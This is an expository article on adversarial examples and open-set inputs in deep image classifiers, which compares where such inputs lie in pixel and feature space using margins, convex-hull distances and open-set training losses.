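# Adversarial examples and open-set inputs in the feature spaces of deep networks

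## What are adversarial examples, open-set inputs and feature spaces?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "hammerhead shark". Since about 2012 the strongest classifiers have mostly been deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They are usually right on pictures that resemble those examples, but they can also be confidently wrong. Researchers have studied two kinds of confident error for more than a decade. In the first, someone alters a familiar picture so slightly that a person notices nothing relevant, but the network gives it a different label. In the second, an unaltered picture shows something that is not on the list, and the network gives it one of the listed labels anyway.

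The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the picture from a class outside the list is an open-set input, or an unknown. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) note in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the work that treats them together. Whether the problems are related depends largely on where each kind of input lies relative to the training data and to the boundaries between classes. The answer can change with the space in which these positions are measured.

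### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these to lie between 0 and 1. If the numbers are used as coordinates, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. Two images are close in pixel space when their values nearly match at each position, but this closeness is a poor guide to what the images show. A photograph of a cat and the same photograph shifted a few pixels to the left can be further apart than photographs of two different animals on the same lawn.

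A network moves this point through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features, which are the coordinates of a point h in feature space. ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, has 512 features. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then for those that scored highest along a random direction through the same layer. In the networks of that time, both sets of images shared recognisable traits, which is some reason to study the space as a whole instead of one coordinate at a time.

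What remains is a linear step. For each class i the network holds a weight vector wᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and computes a score, the logit zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's label is the class with the largest logit, and the probability of that class is called the network's confidence. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent and a difference of 7 gives 99.9 per cent.

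Softmax has no output for "none of these". The probabilities of the known classes sum to one, so the top probability in a ten-class network cannot fall below 10 per cent. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, describe the result as a partition of the whole space among the known classes, including regions with no training examples.

A confidence threshold would catch unfamiliar inputs if classifiers gave them low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, with mixed results. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 per cent on random noise. They blame the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. But a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90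 per cent of the time, and CIFAR-10 photographs scored higher than unfamiliar scenes 95 per cent of the time. Confidence was therefore fairly useful for ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, though misleading as a probability. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, still considers the detection problem unsolved, partly because some unfamiliar inputs produce very little uncertainty and some ordinary ones produce a lot.

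The logits also fix the decision boundaries. Classes i and j meet where zᵢ = zⱼ. Both logits are linear in h, so these points form a flat surface perpendicular to wᵢ − wⱼ, and for an input with label i the school formula for the distance from a point to a plane gives

distance to the boundary with class j = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for any linear classifier with several classes. Applying it to the last layer gives the margin in feature space. The margin in pixel space has no closed form, because the layers before the last one are nonlinear. The DeepFool algorithm estimates it by treating the network as linear around the current image, stepping to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changes.

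### A small change that flips the label

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest perturbation r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label while keeping x + r a valid image. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading network of the period, classified a whole column of altered pictures as "ostrich".

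An adversarial change fools a classifier because of its direction rather than its size, and a random change almost never has a harmful direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became barely readable, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

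The usual formal definition, which Karunanayake and colleagues also adopt, swaps the search for a shortest step for a fixed budget ε. An adversarial example for x is an input

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the classifier's label and the norm ‖·‖ₚ says how to measure the perturbation δ. Two norms dominate. The maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm (p = 2) is ordinary straight-line length. For CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the standard budgets as 8/255 in the maximum norm, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. These are quite different allowances. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

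A person is supposed to see no relevant difference between x and x′. The formula doesn't measure this judgement directly but uses ε as a proxy, and how well that works depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed changes of 0.25 per pixel on handwritten digits, which would be obvious in a photograph. They argued that a digit is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read it easily.

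How an attacker uses the perturbation budget strongly affects any later measurement. A minimal attack such as DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. Its average perturbation had about 0.2 per cent of the image's length on GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet classifier, and 2.3 per cent on a CIFAR-10 network. Just past the boundary, the top two logits are nearly equal, so confidence in the new label is low. Other attacks go further. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the network's error. One of their digit classifiers mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

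Those networks had no protection. Later networks built to resist attack do better, but a sizeable gap remains. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from a public robustness leaderboard, and their accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranged from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent.

### Inputs from outside the list

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper coined "out-of-distribution detection". The term is broad. If the training set holds photographs of certain dog breeds, a drawing of a dog, a breed missing from the set and a fire engine are all out of distribution. Only the fire engine is an open-set input, because it belongs to a new class.

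Researchers describe the difference as one between covariate shift, which changes the appearance of inputs but not their classes, and semantic shift, which introduces new classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026) treats open-set recognition as semantic shift with a largely unchanged input domain, as when a classifier trained on some bird species is given a photo of another species taken in the same way. Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift and place them closer to the training distribution than any other kind of shifted input.

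Unknowns also differ in how unfamiliar they are. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Valdenegro-Toro lists the related photographs of CIFAR-100 as "near" OOD and handwritten digits or textures as "far" OOD. Near inputs are harder to detect because they resemble known classes. Fooling images are at the unfamiliar end of the range. People cannot recognise them, but a network assigns them to a class with high confidence.

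Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the open-set problem its mathematical form. They started from an observation about linear classifiers, which label an entire half of the space as positive and so will classify points very far from any training sample. The region far from known data they call open space. A classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there, and every bit of open space to which it does assign one adds to its risk. For a single class of interest, with f(x) = 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, they define open space risk as

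R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here O is the open space with a positive label, and S is a large ball that contains both O and all the positive training examples. The ratio is the share of the positively labelled space that has no data to support it. A classifier could reduce the ratio to zero by labelling nothing as positive, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise it together with the error on the training data.

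Their definition does not specify how to measure "far", either the distance to use or the space to measure it in, as Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Bendale and Boult argued for measuring in feature space instead of pixel space. With their OpenMax method, they first asked whether some layer of a network turns both unknowns and adversarial images into outliers.

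### Four points in a two-feature space

As a toy example, suppose a network has two classes, cat and lorry, and only two features, which serve directly as the two logits. Cats cluster around the point (8, 1) and lorries around (1, 8). The weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the norm of their difference is √2, and the boundary is the diagonal line where the two features are equal. A typical cat has a lead of 7, so its confidence is 99.9 per cent and its margin is 7/√2 ≈ 4.95.

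Suppose the network now receives four troublesome inputs. Two are unknowns. A spoon activates neither feature much and lands at (1, 1), while a tiger activates the cat feature very strongly and lands at (20, 5). The other two are pictures of a typical cat after an attack. A minimal attack moves the picture to (4.4, 4.5), and a strong one moves it further, to (1.5, 7.5).

| Input | Position | Label | Confidence | Margin | Distance to nearest class centre |
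|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, weak features | (1, 1) | tie | 50% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Unknown, strong features | (20, 5) | cat | 99.99997% | 10.61 | 12.65 |
| Cat after minimal attack | (4.4, 4.5) | lorry | 52.5% | 0.07 | 4.88 |
| Cat after strong attack | (1.5, 7.5) | lorry | 99.8% | 4.24 | 0.71 |

A rule that rejects anything below 90 per cent confidence catches the spoon and the minimally attacked cat but not the tiger, which gets a higher confidence than any typical cat. Using the margin instead doesn't help, because with two classes both measure the same difference of logits on different scales. They depend only on how far a point is from the boundary, not on where it lies along it. Adding 100 to each feature of a typical cat moves the point 141 units, to (108, 101), without changing its confidence or margin.

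The tiger's position is 2.5 times that of an ordinary cat at (8, 2), and this scaling raises the lead from 6 to 15. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves something similar for whole networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where the leads between logits generally keep growing. Under a mild condition on the weights, confidence then approaches 100 per cent for almost every starting point. Real pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues also show that not all classifiers behave this way. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from stored examples, give nearly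 equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Distance to the nearest class centre does reflect the stretch. If nearly all genuine cats and lorries lie within 3 units of their centres, a cut-off at 3 rejects the spoon, the tiger and the minimally attacked cat. Rejecting the attacked cat depends on the classes being this tight. If they spread to 5 units and the cut-off rises to match, the attacked cat, at 4.88, is accepted as a lorry, while the spoon and the tiger are still rejected.

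The same cut-off illustrates open space risk. If S is a ball of radius 100 around the origin, the plain softmax rule labels half of it "cat", an area of about 15,700 square units. Real cats occupy a disc of only about 28 square units, so about 99.8 per cent of the area labelled "cat" is open space. That share approaches 100 per cent as the ball grows. A rule that accepts cats only inside the disc has an open space risk of zero.

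That rule, and its counterpart for lorries, would not detect the strong attack. The attacked cat sits 0.71 units from the lorry centre, deep inside the region that genuine lorries fill, and gets the same 99.8 per cent confidence that a genuine lorry would get there. No test that uses only these two features could tell them apart. Boult and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that an unfamiliar input need not look uncertain to the system. The tiger is one such input, but the strongly attacked cat looks neither uncertain nor unfamiliar.

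In pixel space the positions are almost reversed. The attack moves the cat 9.2 units in feature space but hardly changes its pixels. Its pixel distance from the nearest training image can therefore grow by no more than the length of the perturbation, so it remains about as close to the training data as an ordinary picture of a cat. The tiger's distance has no such limit, and it may be near some training image or far from all of them. The network gives both images a wrong label with more than 99 per cent confidence. Distance from the training images might explain the mistake about the tiger, but it doesn't seem to explain the mistake about the cat.

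## How far are ordinary test images from the training data?

An image's distance from the training data means little without a baseline. The test set is the natural baseline because its images come from the same source as the training images, and the network classifies most of them correctly despite never having processed them before. Several groups have checked whether test images, usually from CIFAR-10, lie inside the region that the training images enclose, and found that most lie outside it.

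### The convex hull and its nearest point

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A point q belongs to the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N exactly when it is a weighted average of them:

q = α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its examples. In pixel space, such an average is a blend of photographs, like a multiple exposure. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a model as interpolating when its input lies inside this hull and extrapolating when the input lies outside it.

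Computing all the faces of a hull is infeasible in high dimension, but checking whether a single point lies inside it takes fairly little computation. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) write the check as a linear programme that searches for weights satisfying the conditions above. If no such weights exist, the point is outside the hull. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) uses an equivalent test, which searches for a flat surface with the test image on one side and the whole training set on the other.

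To find out how far outside a point lies, one projects it onto the hull:

minimise ‖q − Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ‖² over the weights α, subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The problem is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum, and the nearest point is unique. The hull distance is the distance from q to this point, and it is zero when q is inside the hull. The training images with positive weights are called the support images. There are usually few of them. For example, one CIFAR-10 test image had 26, out of 50,000 training images.

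In the cat-and-lorry example, if the training set contains only one cat, at (8, 1), and one lorry, at (1, 8), the hull is the line segment between them. The spoon at (1, 1) projects to the midpoint, (4.5, 4.5), with a weight of ½ on each training point and a hull distance of 4.95. The midpoint is also on the decision boundary, so a point can be inside the hull even when the network has no basis for choosing its class.

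### Why new images fall outside

With a single feature, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the N training images, each of the N + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest value, and likewise the smallest. The chance that the new image falls outside the interval is therefore at most 2/(N + 1), or 0.004 per cent for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

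Checking each of the 3,072 pixel values against its training range would be expected to flag at most about 12 per cent of test images. Lying inside the convex hull is a much stricter condition. A point in the hull must stay within the training range along every direction, including every weighted combination of pixels, and the set of possible directions grows very quickly with the dimension.

Random points in a ball give a case simple enough to calculate. Let the ball have radius 1 and d dimensions, with its centre at the origin, and suppose a point p lies in the hull of N points. Then ‖p‖² is a weighted average of the products p·xᵢ, so at least one of these products is ≥ ‖p‖². Geometrically, this puts p inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that xᵢ. The smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume of the large one. Since N such balls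 cover the whole hull,

chance that a new random point lies in the hull ≤ N / 2ᵈ

For 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, the chance is below 4 × 10⁻²⁶. Even odds would take at least 6 × 10²⁹ points.

Balestriero and colleagues base their argument on a theorem from the 1980s about the same setting. As they state it, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull when N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and almost surely outside when N is smaller. In 100 dimensions that threshold is about 10¹³ points. This cannot be right for a new point, because the bound above puts the chance of landing inside the hull below 10⁻¹⁷ with that many points. A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies instead to how many random points can all be corners of their own hull. For example, *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) shows that for up to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ random points in a 100-dimensional ball, there is a more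 than 99 per cent chance that a flat surface can separate each point from the rest, which makes every point a corner. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) had guaranteed this only for up to 2.74 million points.

Far more points are needed for the hull to contain a new point. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that, in the limit of large d, the hull fills a share e⁻ˣ of the ball when the number of points is about (d/2x)^(d/2). Using their formula as an approximation at d = 100, a new point has an even chance of falling inside the hull when there are roughly 10⁹³ points. The correction therefore strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

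Because the argument assumes random points in a ball, it also needs measurements on real photographs. Balestriero and colleagues fed three datasets through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the convex hull of the training images in those features.

| Dataset | Inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
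|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using more features cannot raise these shares. If a weighted average of training images matches a test image on all 512 features, it also matches on any 30 of them, so a test image outside the hull on 30 features is also outside on all 512. Training did not bring the images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues found 15 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images inside the hull at 30 dimensions when they used a random linear map, and none when they used the trained network.

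Even if photographs lie on a data manifold of low dimension, new ones can still fall outside the convex hull of the training set. Balestriero and colleagues found this effect in artificial data from a single curve that winds through many dimensions. One number is enough to locate a point on the curve, but new points still fell outside the hull unless the training set was exponentially large. The result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large for a bent curve.

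### Distances in pixel space

Almost any new image will be outside the hull, so the useful measurement is how far outside. Yousefzadeh projected the CIFAR-10 test images onto the hull of the training set in pixel space. All of them lay outside, at distances between 1 and 27 per cent of the hull's diameter (the distance between the two training images furthest apart), with a mean of 10 per cent. The table shows these percentages as lengths, with the standard Euclidean attack budget of 0.5 for scale.

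| Distance | Pixel values 0–255 | Pixel values 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the hull | 13,621 | 53.4 |
| Mean distance between two training images | 4,838 | 19.0 |
| Farthest test image to hull | about 3,500 | about 14 |
| Mean test image to hull | about 1,360 | about 5.3 |
| Closest pair of training images | 701 | 2.7 |
| Nearest test image to hull | about 140 | about 0.5 |
| Standard Euclidean attack budget | 128 | 0.5 |

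Yousefzadeh calls the extrapolation moderate, a judgement that depends partly on the distance used for comparison. The diameter is 96 per cent of the distance between opposite corners of the pixel cube, such as pure black and pure white (14,133), so it reflects one extreme pair of pictures. The average hull distance is 28 per cent of the mean distance between two training images, and almost twice the distance between the closest pair. Spread evenly over the image, it would change every pixel value by about 25 brightness steps, which is easily visible.

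Attack budgets are much smaller than the distances between test images and the hull of the training data. An attack can change an image's distance from the hull by at most the attack's own length. With a budget of 0.5, an image that starts 5.3 units from the hull stays between 4.8 and 5.8 units away. The distance varies far more than that across ordinary test images.

Projection also changes what the images show. When Yousefzadeh replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with its nearest point on the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) describes most of the projections as vague and ambiguous, and says people would struggle with them as well. Some of the damage arises because only 27 per cent of the support images had the same label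 as the test image they supported, so the projection of a car might blend a few cars with ships, deer and dogs.

To check whether any data in 3,072 dimensions would give similar distances to the hull, Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of the training and test images, which destroys the pictures, and measured again. The shuffled test images were still outside the hull of the shuffled training images, and further away. Yousefzadeh describes the increase in distance as "orders of magnitude" but gives no figures.

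That cannot be literally true, since the whole pixel cube is only about ten times as wide as the mean hull distance. The limit is probably tighter, because the mean of thousands of shuffled images is almost uniform grey and lies in their hull. Shuffling does not change an image's distance from uniform grey, which is around 3,500 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, judging by the mean distance between pairs. Shuffling could therefore raise the mean hull distance to at most about two and a half times its original value. Real test images are still plausibly nearer to the hull than noise is, because photographs share structure that a blend can partly reproduce.

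Pixel distance is also a flawed measure of unfamiliarity because it depends on brightness as well as content. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the CIFAR-10 test images furthest from the hull were mostly images dominated by white or black. Such images lie near the edges of the pixel cube whatever they show. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane against a white sky could therefore be further from the hull than a photograph of a strange object in average lighting.

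### Distances in feature space

In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) made the same measurements in the feature space of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's last hidden layer has only 64 features. For every test image, the study measured the margin and the distance to the convex hull of all the training images' features.

The feature-space margin is calculated much like the point-to-plane distance given earlier, but with two constraints on the nearest boundary point. It must have no negative coordinates, because ReLU never outputs them, and no other class may score higher there. Finding this point is a convex optimisation problem, so this margin can be computed exactly, whereas the pixel-space margin is an estimate.

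The first image in the test set is a cat. Its features lie 0.508 units from the hull and 2.546 units from the nearest boundary, where the label would change to "bird". The "dog" boundary is almost as close, at 2.629, and the "truck" boundary is the furthest of the nine, at 3.849. Every feature vector within 2.546 units of the image's features also gets the label "cat", and that region contains the features of 437 training images and 69 other test images.

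All the other test images were outside the hull too. For 78.3 per cent of them, as for the cat, the hull was closer than the nearest decision boundary. In pixel space the boundary is usually closer. A tiny perturbation is enough to reach it, while an image has to change visibly to reach the hull.

Moving every test image to its nearest hull point in feature space left the network's accuracy unchanged, whereas the same projection in pixel space reduced it to 33 per cent. By definition, 78.3 per cent of the images could not cross a decision boundary when moved, since they are closer to the hull than to any boundary. The other 21.7 per cent could have crossed one, but the study found no boundary between them and the hull.

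The support images also match better in feature space, where 78 per cent of them had the same label as the test image, compared with 27 per cent in pixel space. Random choice among ten equally common classes would give 10 per cent. Some improvement is expected, because the network is trained to place images of one class on the same side of each boundary. But the test images were not used in training, so their matches show that this arrangement carries over to new images.

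Test image 732, a bird photographed among parallel wires, is one of the exceptions. It was 0.3745 units from a decision boundary and 2.143 from the hull of the training data. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the image's features moved 5.21 units, its distance to the hull fell to 0.605, and its distance to the boundary rose to 1.225. The wires had put a familiar kind of object far from the training data, so a large hull distance does not by itself indicate a new class. Yousefzadeh suggests using the gap between the two distances as a sign of ambiguous images and a small distance to the boundary as a sign of attacked ones.

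These results come from one small network and one dataset, and there seems to be no published replication of the feature-space comparison on newer or larger models. Other work, including the ResNet-18 results of Balestriero and colleagues, also supports the finding that images fall outside the hull. The 78.3 per cent figure lacks this broader support and could change with the architecture or training method, because it depends on how tightly a network clusters its training images and how far apart it places the classes.

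### Near the hull or near the data

The hull contains every blend of training points, including blends of different classes, so it may have large empty regions inside. In the toy example, the midpoint between cats and lorries has a hull distance of zero even though no training image lies near it. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model may therefore do better on a point just outside the hull that has close neighbours than on a point in a sparse region inside it. They also warn that the hull test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than training points, because the hull is then flat and a new point will almost never lie in it. CIFAR-10 is not this extreme, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions.

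Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects to measuring hulls in the full feature space. If two units respond to a single underlying quantity, each most strongly at a different value, their pair of responses traces a curve as the quantity changes. The hull of two training points on this curve is the straight segment joining them. New points on the curve between them lie off that segment, and so outside the hull, even though their underlying quantity is between those of the training points.

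Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to recover such underlying quantities. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Here the inputs were the 128 features of small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. With only four to eight numbers in the narrow layer, the original classifier worked about as well on the reconstructed features as on the real ones. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

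The result is compatible with the table above, where at least 90 per cent of test images were inside the hull with ten features. The dispute is over which space to use for the test. Balestriero and colleagues distrust compressed spaces, and they use the corners of a hypercube to show why. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but eight standard methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions placed many of them in the interior. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression, unlike those drawings, was checked and found to keep the information that the classifier needs. It may still have discarded whatever made a test image unusual, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would need.

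Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training images predicted whether the network would be right better than hull membership did. This pattern was stronger in better networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both descriptions are probably correct, so a prediction can be close to interpolation along the manifold and still be extrapolation from the hull.

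### The gap between classes

The hull distance ignores labels, so it cannot show whether an image of a cat is close to an image of a dog. This matters for adversarial examples because a person must still see the same animal after the small change. If images from different classes were almost touching in pixel space, no classifier could be both accurate and resistant to small changes.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. They used the maximum norm, so their figures are not comparable with the Euclidean distances above. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

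| Dataset | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set | Typical attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 in at least one pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 8. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

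Gaps of this size allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose all classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Changing an image by less than r keeps it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps. Yang and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle on these datasets, and attribute the poor robustness of existing networks to the training methods.

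However, the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a real training set contains only a sample. A new cat is at least 0.22 from every training dog, but the gaps do not guarantee that it is closer to any training cat.

A robust classifier can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem that proves this. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase the signal with a change of size δ. A classifier that applies the rule to the first d − 1 coordinates is also always right, and it is robust, but it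 has to learn the rule one combination at a time.

With 50,000 training examples, 23 binary coordinates are enough to keep any learning method's accuracy under attack below 51 per cent, averaged over all possible rules. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2 per cent of them. For the rest, the method can only guess once the attacker has erased the last coordinate.

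Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same difficulty in the natural images of CIFAR-10. More training data reliably improved robust accuracy. When they projected the images onto directions that hold only a tiny part of the variation in the data, networks could still classify the images well. A network can therefore learn from signals so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite them, even though the images lie far from those of any other class.

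## Where do inputs from unknown classes land in feature space?

The features of a test image from a known class usually lie just outside the convex hull of the training features. Ordinary training doesn't determine where the features of an image from an unknown class should go, and two well-supported results seem to conflict on where they land. In experiments, unknowns tend to produce short feature vectors near the centre of feature space, like the spoon at (1, 1) in the toy example. But a theorem shows that a ReLU network assigns almost full confidence to some class when an input moves far enough in almost any direction, which suggests that unknowns are more like the tiger at (20, 5).

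### Short feature vectors

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network, LeNet++, on the ten handwritten digits of MNIST. Its last hidden layer has only two features, so they could plot every image as a point. The digits formed ten lobes pointing outwards from the origin. Unknowns, such as characters from the Devanagari script, overlapped with these lobes but generally lay closer to the origin. Feature vectors averaged 32.3 units in length for unknowns and 94.9 for known digits.

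Even a short feature vector can produce high confidence. Shrinking the typical cat's vector, (8, 1), to a third of its length reduces its lead from 7 to 2.33, which still gives 91 per cent confidence. LeNet++ likewise assigned most Devanagari characters a high probability for some digit.

Xia, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition*, attribute the short vectors to how a convolutional network computes features. Each filter works as a template whose output is large where the image matches it and small elsewhere. Training fits the templates to the known classes, so an unknown matches few of them. They compared the last convolutional layer's responses to a "2", an "8" and a photograph of a cat in networks trained on digits. The cat gave the weakest responses, though three images are only an illustration. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021),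 in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, plotted the features that a digit network produced for whole datasets of Japanese characters, house numbers and photographs. They also describe most unknowns as falling in a limited region of low magnitude.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed a general version of this idea, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a network's scores reflect the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. On this view, the spoon gets a low score because it has no fur or wheels, and its own shape contributes nothing. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) accordingly uses the name "familiarity scores" for rules that rank inputs this way, including softmax confidence. If the hypothesis is right, such scores would tend to miss an unknown object that appears beside a known one. A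 photograph of a spoon beside a cat contains all the usual features of a cat, so the spoon would do little to lower the score.

### Moving unknowns to the origin

Dhamija and colleagues then trained networks to exaggerate the difference in length. They added example images from outside the known classes to the training set and gave them a loss function of their own. For a known image of class c, their entropic open-set loss is the usual −log p_c. For an example unknown, with C known classes, it is

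−(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ

This is smallest when all classes have the same probability. If the last layer has no offsets, so that zᵢ = wᵢ·h, the feature vector h = 0 achieves this minimum because it makes every logit zero. But so does any h perpendicular to all the weight vectors, however long it is. Their second loss, called objectosphere, removes this freedom by adding a penalty on length:

- λ‖h‖² for an example unknown, which leaves h = 0 as the only minimum
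- λ max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)² for a known image, which pushes its features at least ξ units from the origin

The table shows the results for LeNet++, with handwritten letters as the example unknowns. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally.

| Training loss | Mean length, known | Mean length, unknown | Mean entropy, known | Mean entropy, unknown |
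|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entropic open-set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.98 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 2.03 |

With ordinary training, the feature vectors of unknown inputs differ in length from those of known inputs, but the network's outputs barely reflect this. With either new loss, the unknowns move almost to the origin and their outputs become close to uniform.

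### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in networks trained without examples of unknowns. They compared each network's predictions with the constant prediction that has the lowest average training loss. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training set, which is 10 per cent per class for CIFAR-10. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. Across eight datasets of images and text, the predictions moved closer to the constant as the test sets became more unusual.

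Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers and found that the features of an unusual input lie less in the directions that the next layer's weights use most, so multiplying them by those weights gives a smaller result. This shrinkage grows from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input. They also calculated what the network would output if a late layer carried no signal, and the result was close to the best constant prediction.

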